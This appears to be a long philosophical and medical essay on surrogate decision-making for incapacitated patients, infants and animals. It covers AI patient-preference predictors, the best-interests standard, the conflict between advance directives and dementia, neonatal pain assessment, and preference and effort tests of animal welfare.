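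Researchers in Switzerland and Germany tested whether machine learning could predict if people would want resuscitation should their heart or breathing stop. The Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models based on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. One used only demographic facts, one used what a hospital would probably have on record, and one also used information about personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The models were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, and all three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners.

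*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63.3 per cent of 667 people from the same Swiss survey wanted resuscitation. Assuming that everybody wanted it would therefore have been right about 63 per cent of the time. The best model, at 70.6 per cent, seems to have done only about seven percentage points better than this rule, which uses no information about the person. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ.

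Meier and colleagues found that people correctly identified between 35 and 81 per cent of their partners' wishes, depending on the question, although over 80 per cent thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt they knew were right more often than those who didn't, so confidence was some evidence of accuracy, but people were far too confident overall.

### A model of one particular patient

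A predictor based on surveys will do worst with unusual people. Without data showing that Hannah is a Jehovah's Witness, it will predict that she would want a blood transfusion. To solve this, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Engineers would take a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and train it further on the patient's emails, questionnaires, medical records and perhaps social media posts. Doctors would then ask it what the patient would choose.

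Earp and colleagues had not completed or formally tested a detailed prototype when they wrote their paper. The National University of Singapore is developing a version that learns a person's priorities by taking her through a series of scenarios, according to NUS's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. If Arthur used it before his stroke, he could state directly how much discomfort he would accept for another year of life.

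In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well the language model GPT-4 could learn preferences. They used the answers of real people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, each of whom made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, cost and side-effects on health. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In another experiment, it was right 53 per cent of the time after seeing five choices and 64 per cent after seeing ten.

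Cheng and colleagues describe this as comparable to human surrogates, but no surrogates took part. The 68 per cent in the older review came from different questions, so a similar percentage doesn't show similar skill. Few real patients will have made 28 neat choices between treatments before they fall ill, though newer, better models than GPT-4 may need fewer examples. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models tend to exaggerate majority opinions and show less variety than people do. That would be a serious fault in a tool meant to recognise the patient who disagrees with the majority.

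Medical records can also mislead a model. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that they often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. Some of them want more treatment, and some may distrust a doctor who suggests doing less, but a model trained only on the orders cannot distinguish these reasons.

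Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a predictor faces a dilemma. If Arthur once wrote an email about ventilators, Jane and the doctors can read it themselves, and they will understand it better in its original context. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what other people want. This seems right about a single revealing email. It is less clearly right about 30 years of messages that never mention a ventilator but often show how he coped with illness and with depending on others. Jane could not read them all in an afternoon, but a program that found the 20 most relevant messages and showed them to her might provide most of a predictor's benefit without predicting what he would want.

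Nobody can fully check a prediction about a real patient. Earp and colleagues point out that Arthur can't confirm it now and never will if he dies. If he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. Researchers therefore have to test the tools by asking competent people hypothetical questions, as they do when testing surrogates. These tests measure how well a tool predicts what people say in advance they would want, and people are sometimes wrong about that.

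### Whether prediction is respect

A deeper objection is that even a perfect prediction would not respect Arthur. The bioethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argued that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding his reasons, which a person who has shared his life can do but a language model cannot. (Starke and Jox later helped build the Swiss predictor.) Earp and colleagues reply that if you want to respect your grandfather's wishes, it helps to know that he would not want treatment if he were in a coma, even if you don't know why.

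The reply is persuasive if respect means acting in line with Arthur's values. But no prediction, including Jane's guess, lets him make the decision himself, and neither does hypothetical consent. So the objection is a reason not to treat any prediction as his consent, but it gives little reason to prefer Jane's guess to a more accurate one.

But Arthur may have had wishes about who should decide as well as about treatment. Suppose he told Jane, "If it comes to it, you choose," knowing that she might guess wrong. If the doctors then follow a computer instead, they override a decision he made. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) write in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* that most patients want their loved ones to make these decisions. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in their advance instructions whether they would rather rely on a surrogate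 or a predictor.

Howard and colleagues also interviewed 26 Americans who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One compared it to having a second head to think with. The other five would not have used it because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. Many wanted the surrogate to keep the final say. They also worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the tool would be biased against minorities. The group was small and clinicians had put its members forward, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

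Their support is easy to understand because the task is so hard. In one study Howard and colleagues cite, a third of those who made decisions for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82 per cent of those who made end-of-life decisions. If Jane learned that most men like her father would refuse the ventilator, she might find it easier to live with having refused it for him.

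### The best-interests standard

If nobody can tell what Arthur would have chosen, the doctors have to ask what would be best for him. That depends on how treatment is likely to affect him and on what makes his life go well. The danger is that they will judge the second by their own values, perhaps by assuming that a man who can't speak has little to live for.

Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is meant to prevent this. Whoever decides for Arthur may not rely merely on his age, appearance or condition. They must consider whether he is likely to regain capacity and when, and must encourage him to take part as fully as he can. They must also consider his past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything he wrote while he had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced him. Where practicable and appropriate, they must consult anyone he named and those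 who care for him. If the treatment would keep him alive, they must not be motivated by a desire to bring about his death.

In England, doctors consider what Arthur would have wanted as part of deciding what is best for him, rather than trying substituted judgement first and turning to best interests only if it fails. Jane can tell them about his values, but she does not have the final say unless he or a court formally gave her the power to decide. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the purpose of the best interests test is to look at the matter from the patient's point of view.

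The case of Mr B, where the judge stated the rule about competent refusals, also shows how much weight a patient's wishes can have when he isn't competent. Mr B was 73, had a long-standing mental illness and would soon die without an amputation, which he fiercely opposed. Unlike C, he lacked the capacity to refuse it. The judge visited him in hospital and decided that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests. Mr B believed that angels spoke to him, and the judge treated this belief as a faith that was part of who he was rather than a symptom to discount. Like Carl, the confused patient in Groll's example, Mr B got his way because someone else gave his wishes great weight in deciding what was good for him, even though his refusal wasn't binding.

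The standard's weakness is that Parliament did not rank the things a decision-maker must consider. Arthur may always have said he would hate to depend on others, but may now smile whenever Jane comes in. One doctor may give more weight to his old values and another to his present pleasure, and both can follow section 4 carefully. The section lists what they must consider, but they still need a view about welfare to decide how to weigh it.

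### The challenge from supported decision-making

Many disability advocates think nobody should make Arthur's decision for him. Under Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them the support they need to use it. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace substitute decision-making with *supported decision-making*. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wants others to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not her best interests.

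Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, uses Groll's distinction to explain how surrogate and supported decision-making differ. A surrogate may give a person's wishes great weight but still makes the decision. In supported decision-making, others help the person understand her options and express a choice, which they must then treat as settling the matter.

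This challenge is valuable in Arthur's case because a stroke can destroy speech without destroying understanding. A speech therapist with picture cards might discover that he knows what a ventilator is and does not want one, so the doctors would no longer have to guess. Even if he can't manage this, the attempt takes little effort and may show them something about what he wants.

The idea is harder to apply to someone who cannot form a view about the treatment at all. Barclay argues that insisting on supported decision-making can be disrespectful to some people with severe cognitive disabilities, because it may suggest that they matter less than others or have no rich inner life. Suppose a woman pushes away a spoonful of medicine because it is bitter. If her carers say she has decided to die, they treat her reaction to a taste as everything she cares about. A surrogate who hides the medicine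 in jam may be taking her interests more seriously.

Under the committee's fallback, someone still has to interpret Arthur's will and preferences, and the people most likely to do so are the relatives and doctors who were so often wrong in the studies. Asking them what he wants instead of what is best for him stops them from overruling him for his own good, but it doesn't make them better at answering.

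### When earlier and present wishes conflict

All these methods assume that a person's earlier values are a guide to her present interests. Dementia can make this doubtful. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had got to know. She turned the pages of mystery novels in no particular order, painted much the same picture every day, and seemed one of the happiest people the student had ever met. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Now she has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably cure it.

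Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interests. *Experiential interests* are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. *Critical interests* are in what makes a life genuinely better, such as close relationships, achievement, or living up to one's ideals. Antibiotics would serve Margo's experiential interests. But she can no longer judge her life as a whole, so Dworkin thought we should rely on the judgement she made when she could. On his view, respecting the document serves her critical interests and her autonomy, even though most of us would find it very hard to let a happy woman die.

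The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a patient's interests depend on what the patient is capable of now. Andrew Franklin-Hall, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2024), quotes her as calling it "nonsense" to say that dignity and privacy affect the welfare of many patients with severely reduced mental abilities. Dresser also doubted that most people live by a grand plan that dementia could spoil, and pointed out that healthy people who sign such documents may know very little about life with dementia.

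The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agreed with Dworkin that earlier values can matter, but thought he turned to them too soon. A person can value something without judging her whole life, as long as she thinks it worthwhile, can say something about why, and recognises that she might be mistaken. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this. If Margo thinks her painting is worth doing and is ashamed when she does it badly, Jaworska would go by her present values, as we do with anyone whose values have changed. In later work, Jaworska required only the ability to care deeply and steadily about something.

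Franklin-Hall thinks Dworkin and Jaworska are both wrong to give all the authority to either the earlier person or the present one. His example is Mr Amato, who lives contentedly in a care home, where he has friends. He walks about half-undressed and does not seem to mind, though he used to think privacy was part of living with dignity. Franklin-Hall asks whether Mr Amato can still understand what privacy meant to him and why. If he can, and no longer cares, he has revised his values and his children should accept it. If he can't, he has lost the old value without rejecting it, and it still bears on what is good for him, as do his new friendships.

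This allows more sensible decisions than a rule that makes one set of values override the other. His children can ask the staff to keep him dressed without taking him away from his friends. It helps less with Margo, because doctors cannot compromise between her present pleasure and her earlier wishes by giving her half a course of antibiotics.

The main question is whether something can be good for Margo when she can no longer care about it. A hedonist will say no and give her the antibiotics. A desire theorist who counts desires over a whole life may say yes, because Margo spent decades wanting her life not to end like this and has lacked that wish for only a few years.

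Her reason for signing also matters. If she refused treatment because she expected dementia to be miserable, her happiness shows that her forecast was wrong, and the document is poor evidence of her interests. If she expected to be happy but did not want her family to remember her that way, her happiness doesn't count against her reason. People who write such instructions could make them much more useful by explaining their reasons.

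### The Dutch case

The Dutch courts faced a real case of this conflict, which was harder because the doctor did more than withhold treatment. A woman with Alzheimer's disease had written that she wanted euthanasia if she had to move into a nursing home for people with dementia. In a later version, she wrote that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. By the time she moved into a home in 2016, aged 74, she could no longer decide about euthanasia. She was often distressed. She sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times that it wasn't bad enough yet.

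The woman's doctor concluded that her patient was suffering unbearably, and the independent doctors she consulted agreed that the conditions for euthanasia were met. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. When the doctor gave the lethal drug, the woman moved to get up, and her family held her while the doctor finished. Prosecutors charged the doctor, and a court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019.

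In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. It ruled that a doctor may act on an earlier written request for euthanasia even if advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will. The other legal conditions still apply, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The request must cover the patient's present situation, but the doctor may interpret unclear wording according to what the patient evidently meant. The doctor must also consider whether anything the patient now says or does counts against going ahead.

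Like Dworkin's view, the ruling lets an earlier decision keep its force, but it is narrower because it requires that the patient be suffering now. A doctor could not use it to end the life of a contented patient like Margo.

Even someone who accepts Dworkin's view can question what the woman had decided. She wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she thought the time was right, so she seems to have kept the final decision for herself. Once she could no longer make it competently, her doctor could read the document either as a request to act in her place or as a request that had lapsed because only she could trigger it. The authority view requires the doctor to obey the woman's decision, but it does not settle which reading is correct.

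On the evidence view, the woman's "not yet" matters even though it was not a competent refusal. It could have meant that she still enjoyed her life enough to want more of it, or that she didn't understand how ill she was. Her distress suggested that living longer was not in her interests. Her movement at the end is weaker evidence, since a heavily sedated person may react to a needle or a touch without having any view about living or dying. Telling her about the sedative beforehand might have frightened her, but it would also have given her one more chance to show what she wanted.

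## Estimating the interests of infants and animals

The Dutch woman's doctor had two documents to interpret, but nothing similar exists for Noor, a three-month-old baby who needs a hernia operation, or for the dog with the abscess. Neither has ever formed a view about surgery or about how much pain is worth bearing for health.

That leaves substituted judgement with almost no evidence. Jane could draw on decades of knowing her father. Noor's mother knows what soothes Noor and what makes her cry, but this doesn't show what Noor would decide about an operation. If she imagines a Noor who understands hernias, she also has to imagine that Noor's values, and she will probably use her own. Asking what Noor will think as an adult doesn't help much either, because if she needed a blood transfusion, the answer might depend on whether Jehovah's Witnesses or atheists raised her.

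Hypothetical consent is harder to apply to a dog than to an unconscious person. Surgeons who want to know whether an unconscious woman would agree to surgery only have to imagine her awake, but a vet has to imagine the dog comparing a minute of pain now with a month of pain later. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, thinks that only humans step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. Even if she underestimates dogs, a dog that could weigh up surgery would be so unlike the real one that its answer would reveal little about the real dog's will.

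American courts have disagreed about whether to ask what a person who has never been able to decide about treatment would choose. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts asked what Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability, would choose if he were competent, taking into account that he was not. It approved withholding chemotherapy, partly because he would not have understood why people were hurting him. Four years later, New York's highest court refused to ask the same question about John Storar, who had cancer and the understanding of a small child. It cited an expert who compared the question to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer. The Massachusetts court claimed to be following the choice Saikewicz would have made, but its best reason was what chemotherapy would be like for him.

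Whoever decides for Noor or the dog has to judge directly what is in their interests. The best-interests standard still applies, but there are no earlier wishes to consider, so the evidence has to come from their bodies and behaviour.

### A pain score for babies

Nurses often measure a young child's pain with the FLACC scale, named after its five items: face, legs, activity, cry and consolability. A nurse watches the child for a few minutes, gives each item 0, 1 or 2, and adds up the scores.

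| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | No particular expression, or a smile | Occasional grimace or frown, or withdrawn | Frequent or constant quivering chin or clenched jaw |
| Legs | Relaxed | Restless or tense | Kicking or drawn up |
| Activity | Lies quietly, moves easily | Squirms or shifts about | Arched, rigid or jerking |
| Cry | None | Moans or whimpers | Cries steadily, screams or sobs |
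| Consolability | Content | Settles with touch, hugging or talking | Hard to comfort |

Suppose that after her operation Noor frowns now and then (1), draws up her legs (2), squirms (1), cries steadily (2) and settles when her mother holds her (1). She scores 7 out of 10, which nurses usually treat as severe pain.

*The FLACC* (1997), by Merkel, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, introduced the scale in a study of 89 children aged two months to seven years who were recovering from surgery. Observers who scored the same child independently gave very similar scores. The scores also matched those from another behavioural scale and nurses' overall impressions of the child's pain. Scores on the new scale fell after the children received painkillers.

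Agreement between observers shows only that they saw the same behaviour. Two people can agree about how loudly a baby is crying and both be wrong about why. The match with nurses' impressions has a similar weakness, because the nurses saw the same faces and heard the same cries. The fall in scores after painkillers is better evidence, because a drug that relieves pain should not do much for a baby who is crying from hunger. But some painkillers also make children drowsy, and a drowsy child cries less whatever the reason.

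A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that something is wrong, but weaker evidence that it is pain. Noor may also score 7 if she is hungry, frightened or cold. Her nurse can try feeding, changing and holding her, and can give pain relief if none of this works. After an operation, the nurse has good reason not to wait long, because she knows surgery hurts. Crellin and colleagues, who reviewed research on the scale in 2015, thought there was too little evidence to support all the ways hospitals were using it.

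A low score can mislead too, and the mistake may be worse. A baby given a drug that paralyses her muscles cannot kick, arch her back or cry, however much pain she is in.

### Surgery on paralysed newborns

In 1985 surgeons in Washington operated on Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby, to close a blood vessel near his heart. The anaesthetist gave him pancuronium, which paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. Jeffrey died about five weeks later, and his mother, Jill Lawson, learned only afterwards that he had had no anaesthetic.

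Jeffrey's treatment was common for much of the twentieth century. Many hospitals operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, often using a paralysing drug alone or with nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which is too weak for major surgery. Some doctors believed that a newborn's brain was too immature to feel pain, or that the pain did not matter because the baby would not remember it. They could cite experiments such as those of the psychologist Myrtle McGraw, who pricked babies with pins and reported in 1941 that newborns often reacted weakly or not at all in their first days. A more respectable reason was that anaesthetics could stop a tiny baby's breathing or make her blood pressure collapse, so even a doctor who thought she might well feel pain could have judged that relieving it was too dangerous.

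K. J. S. Anand and colleagues tested both ideas in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies having the same operation as Jeffrey received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug. Eight of them, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in blood sugar and in adrenaline and other stress hormones. They also had more trouble with circulation and metabolism after the operation.

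In 1992 Anand and Paul Hickey reported a trial with 45 newborns having heart surgery. Thirty received deep anaesthesia with high doses of sufentanil, a drug related to fentanyl, and 15 received lighter anaesthesia with halothane and morphine. Four babies given lighter anaesthesia died after the operation, and none given deep anaesthesia did. With so few babies, the size of the difference is uncertain. The trial compared deep with lighter anaesthesia, so it can't show what happened to babies who had none. But both trials gave doctors reason to doubt that withholding strong painkillers was the cautious choice.

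Neither trial proved that newborns feel pain. Stress hormones can rise during surgery even in an unconscious adult, so a rise in a baby's adrenaline does not show what, if anything, she experiences. The trials were persuasive partly because doctors did not have to settle that question. If babies recover better with fentanyl, giving it to them is in their interests. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors not to withhold anaesthesia merely because of a baby's age or the supposed immaturity of her brain.

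The doctors who had withheld pain relief were wrong to be reassured by the babies' stillness. A paralysed baby lies still whether or not she is in pain, so her stillness has a likelihood ratio of 1, as did Grace's silence while she was sedated. It was also easy to forget that newborns, unlike adults who wake up during surgery, could not complain the next day, even if every operation had been agony. McGraw's newborns were not paralysed, so their weak reactions were some evidence, but a baby who cannot yet control her limbs may feel a pin without pulling away from it.

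### Letting animals choose

In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals, chaired by Roger Brambell, recommended that farmers stop using fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages. It looked uncomfortable, and the committee preferred a heavier rectangular mesh. Hughes and Black tested this by letting hens choose between floors (*The preference of domestic hens for different types of battery cage floor*, 1973). The hens preferred the fine wire, and photographs taken from underneath suggested this was because the fine wire supported their feet at more points.

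Hughes and Black had run a preference test, in which researchers infer what an animal wants from what it chooses or works to obtain. In the simplest version, they give the animal two options and record which it picks more often or spends more time with. They can rank several options by testing them in pairs. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* describes such tests, in which mice preferred almond milk to apple juice, apple juice to tap water, and tap water to a bitter solution of quinine.

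A ranking doesn't show how much any of the options matters to the animal. Hughes and Black's hens may have found the fine wire comfortable, or they may have disliked both floors and disliked one slightly less. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* points out that the mice's preference for almond milk doesn't mean they suffer without it.

Animals may also avoid something good because it is new. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) gave hens a choice between a battery cage and an outside run. Hens that had lived in cages preferred the run only after they had got used to it. If she had tested them once on the first day, she might have concluded that they liked their cages. Dawkins found no preference between the cage and an indoor pen, although the pen was bigger and had wood shavings on the floor. She suggested that the two may have seemed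 too similar for the hens to care which they were in.

The result can also depend on what the animal needs at that moment. According to *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, Dawkins found that hens normally preferred a cage with litter and no food to a wire-floored cage with food, but hungry hens chose the food. Hunger changes people's preferences too, so this does not make hens inconsistent. But an experimenter who tests only well-fed hens will underestimate how much they care about food.

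### Making animals pay

Researchers can find out how much an animal wants something by making the animal work for it. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) used this method in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* to study American mink, which farmers keep in small wire cages for their fur. Wild mink patrol long territories and hunt in water. Critics of fur farming said caged mink must be frustrated, while its defenders said healthy mink that bred well had adapted to captivity.

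The manuscript *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes an experiment in which 16 mink each lived in an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One compartment led to a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Five others each contained either a raised platform, new objects such as traffic cones, a second nest of hay, toys or a plastic tunnel. The seventh was left empty to measure how hard the mink would work for extra space alone. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push open a one-way door. The researchers weighted the doors with between zero and 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight for a week, and recorded every visit.

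Researchers calculated four measures of how much the mink valued each compartment, including the heaviest door a mink would open to reach it and the total effort a mink spent getting in. Another was *consumer surplus*, which economists use to estimate how much more people would pay for something than they have to.

The fourth was *price elasticity*, which shows how quickly visits fall as the door gets heavier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mink visits the pool and the toys 20 times a day each when the door to each weighs half a kilogram. When the doors weigh a kilogram, it visits the pool 16 times and the toys 5 times.

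elasticity for the pool = log(16/20) / log(1/0.5) ≈ −0.32

elasticity for the toys = log(5/20) / log(1/0.5) = −2

A figure close to zero means that the animal keeps working for something as the effort required increases. Similarly, when prices double, people cut back much more on restaurant meals than on bread.

The mink valued the pool most on all four measures. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that they pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay, which came second. A farmer who gave the mink hay but no pool would still be giving them something they worked hard to reach.

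Mason and colleagues then locked 14 of the mink out of certain compartments for a day at a time and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by about 34 per cent when the mink could not reach the pool and by 50 per cent when they had no food. It did not rise when they were shut out of the hay nest or the empty compartment. The manuscript describes the responses to losing the pool and losing food as indistinguishable, but the test statistic it gives for the comparison, 2.47, would normally indicate a significant difference with 14 animals. Even if one of these figures is a misprint, as it may be, the mink plainly minded losing the pool.

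These mink still wanted to swim, even though they had grown up on a farm and came from a line bred in captivity for more than 70 generations. But they had been using the pool for weeks before the researchers took it away. A mink that has never seen a pool may not miss one in the same way, so the cortisol result is weaker evidence about an ordinary farm mink than about one that has lost its pool.

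Effort tests do not always settle disagreements. *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981) found that, to reach litter, hens would enter a cage so small that they could hardly turn around. *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987) found that hens trained to work for changes to their cages cared little about litter compared with space. The two studies set different tasks, and a hen that enters a small cage to scratch in litter for a few minutes might not want to live there.

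Animals sometimes want what harms them and avoid what helps them. A dog will work hard for chocolate, which can poison it, and harder to get away from the vet. Given a choice between the clinic and home, a dog with an abscess would choose home. That choice is good evidence about how the dog will feel over the next ten minutes, but almost no evidence about how it will feel over the next month. Hens' choices between floors deserve more trust, because a hen can learn what a floor is like by standing on it.

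### Stress hormones and pessimistic hens

Choices show what an animal expects to like. To learn how it is doing after months of living somewhere, researchers often measure hormones, heart rate, injuries or behaviour. Hormones are useful because an animal can't hide them, but its cortisol may rise when it runs, mates or plays as well as when it is afraid. Among the mink that lost their pool, those whose cortisol rose most also tended to become more active, so some of the rise may have come from moving about. The activity may have been a sign of frustration, but cortisol measurements alone could not show this.

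A *judgement-bias* test is meant to measure mood more directly. It is based on the finding that anxious people are more likely to read an ambiguous event as bad news. Suppose a hen learns that a white card means food and a black card means an unpleasant puff of air. The researcher then shows her a grey card, and counts walking towards it as optimistic and staying away as pessimistic. Hens in a better mood should approach grey cards more often.

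Results in chickens have been mixed. In *Assessing animal welfare*, Paul, Browne and colleagues describe one study in which chickens seemed more optimistic in a warm room, which they preferred, than in a cold one, and another in which chicks given a stress hormone seemed more pessimistic. But other researchers found no such difference between hens in enriched and basic pens, or between hens that had just been isolated in a strange place and others. A hen may also stay away from a grey card because she is full, or because she has learned that grey cards never bring food.

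Paul and colleagues ran a long experiment to see whether different measures of welfare agreed. They kept laying hens in conditions that most hens either like or dislike. At the end, they tested which conditions each bird preferred, because hens do not all want the same things. Birds whose housing matched their own preference seemed more optimistic in judgement-bias tests after six weeks, but not after 24. They also foraged more on the ground, had slower pulses when handled and had lower blood sugar. Birds in the housing that most hens like also foraged more and had slower pulses, and their leg bones were stronger. But preference was the only sign of welfare associated with the judgement-bias results.

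Perhaps the mood test does not work well in hens, or the study was too small to detect a weak link. The hens' moods may also have adjusted to their housing over the months, as people get used to changes in their lives. An earlier experiment, *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens* (2009), found that many supposed signs of good or bad welfare were unrelated to what hens chose.

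### Why independent measures should agree

No one can check measures of an animal's feelings against the feelings themselves, which Browning (2023) calls a hidden target in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*. A thermometer maker can test a new thermometer against one that works, but Browning points out that no one has a working instrument for feelings to test others against.

She proposes starting with a plausible assumption, such as that painkillers reduce pain. Researchers can give an animal a painkiller and see whether some behaviour changes. If it does, the behaviour is probably a sign of pain, provided the assumption is right. They should then test the same behaviour using a different assumption, perhaps by comparing animals before and after an injury. Each test may be wrong, but it would be a strange coincidence if both were wrong and still gave the same answer.

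Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a kind of cage makes mink suffer. She has three measures, each of which is three times as likely to indicate suffering if the mink are suffering as if they are not. If she uses one measure and it indicates suffering, her probability rises to 0.75. If the measures' errors are independent, she can multiply the likelihood ratios. Two measures that both indicate suffering give a ratio of 9 and a probability of 0.9, and three give a ratio of 27 and a probability of about 0.96.

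But if the second measure is wrong whenever the first is, it adds nothing and leaves her at 0.75. Heart rate and cortisol are a poor pair because exercise raises both. Cortisol and willingness to push a heavy door are a better pair, because exercise might explain a mink's high cortisol but not why it opened the door to the pool more often than the door to the empty compartment. Similarly, testing whether a painkiller calms Noor adds more than having a second nurse listen to her cry.

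The measures also have to agree within individual animals. *Relationships between multiple welfare indicators measured in individual chickens* advises against dropping a measure as redundant unless it closely tracks another within individual birds. A flock's average pulse and average feather condition can both be healthy even when some birds have only a healthy pulse and others have only healthy feathers.

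When measures of welfare disagree, as they did for Paul and colleagues, it may be because welfare has several parts. A hen could have strong legs and a low mood. A hedonist will care about the hen's legs only to the extent that they affect how the hen feels, now or later, while an objective list theorist may value physical health for its own sake. More data can show which measures correlate, but not which of the things they measure are part of a hen's welfare.

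### Assent and dissent without consent

All these methods treat an animal's behaviour as evidence of its interests. Angie Pepper and Richard Healey, whose account of consent gave great weight to control, think this behaviour can also sometimes determine what others may do. In *Interspecies Justice*, they begin by arguing that animals cannot consent.

A dog cannot consent to a walk because consenting means intentionally giving someone permission. To do that, it would have to know that it has rights and can waive them, and then form and communicate an intention to waive them. A dog that runs to the door when its owner picks up the lead shows that it wants to go out, but it probably has no thought about whether its owner is permitted to take it. Pepper and Healey reject the usual explanation, that animals cannot consent because they lack information, since a dog that has been on hundreds of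 walks understands what a walk involves about as well as it needs to.

Pepper and Healey argue that people can want something without consenting to it. If a patient wants an operation but refuses it for religious reasons, his doctor may not operate. They use this case to answer the objection that an owner who responds to her dog's wishes has all the consent she needs, and that requiring more asks too much.

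Pepper and Healey think, however, that an animal can have a right to make a decision without being able to waive that right. It has the right if it has a strong enough interest in controlling that part of its life and is competent to make the decision. Like a person, an animal can be competent to make some decisions but not others. Esther, a pig who lives in a house, knows what being stroked is like. If she walks away, Pepper and Healey think her human companions would wrong her by holding her still and stroking her anyway.

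When an animal has such a right, its assent can serve many of the purposes that consent serves between adults. A dog can assent to a walk by picking up its ball and waiting at the gate. Sometimes letting something happen is enough, as when a dog stands still to be brushed though it could easily leave. But standing still is not enough if someone wants to ride the animal or make it work, because more is at stake. Assent also counts only if the animal understands what is happening and has a real chance to refuse, without anyone threatening or depriving it, so the dog that went limp on the vet's table had not assented.

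Competent dissent gives the animal a claim against interference. Pepper and Healey's main example is Hubert, a stray cat in Canada. Dan opens his back door on winter days and invites him in, but Hubert sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. Dan may think Hubert would be better off by the fire, but on this account he must leave him outside. Hubert's will is structurally decisive, as Bob's was when he refused a feeding tube.

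Suppose a deadly virus is spreading among the local cats. Dan can catch Hubert and have him vaccinated even though Hubert struggles, because Hubert cannot understand viruses or vaccines and so is not competent to decide. His struggling still has some weight, partly because the fear is bad for him and partly because it may be good for him to get what he wants. Another cat, Sorensen, needs an operation for a slightly sore leg but is terrified of the vet. His owner may decide that Sorensen is better off with the sore leg. Sorensen's will is then only substantially decisive, like that of the confused patient Carl.

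The vet with the growling dog can likewise consider whether the dog understands what it is refusing. It does not understand that lancing the abscess will end the pain, so its growl does not rule out the treatment. But the dog does understand petting, so if it backs away when the vet tries to pet it afterward, she should leave it alone.

### Whether dissent is only distress

Someone who holds the evidence view can say that an animal's dissent matters only as a sign of how it feels. On this view, if a dog growls at a vet, the vet should treat the growl as a symptom and address its cause, which might be a sore paw, the muzzle or the smell of other dogs. If a sedative removes the distress and has no other drawbacks, the dog's objection no longer counts against going ahead.

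This explains most of Pepper and Healey's cases just as well. People should stop stroking Esther because she dislikes it, vaccinate Hubert because a few minutes of fear are better than death, and leave Sorensen at home because his fear outweighs the benefit. It also avoids having to decide which choices an animal is competent to make.

Suppose Dan hides a harmless sedative in Hubert's food while the cat is sitting in the snow, carries him indoors and leaves the door open. Suppose also that Hubert wakes up warm, was never distressed and really was better off inside. The distress view implies that Dan has done him a favour, but on Pepper and Healey's view Dan has violated Hubert's right to decide where to sit. Hubert's position resembles that of Nadia, whose nurse secretly gave her a drug that was good for her. But many people who feel that the nurse wronged Nadia will feel less sure about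 Hubert, since he has no idea that anyone could treat him as an equal and can't feel insulted when someone doesn't.

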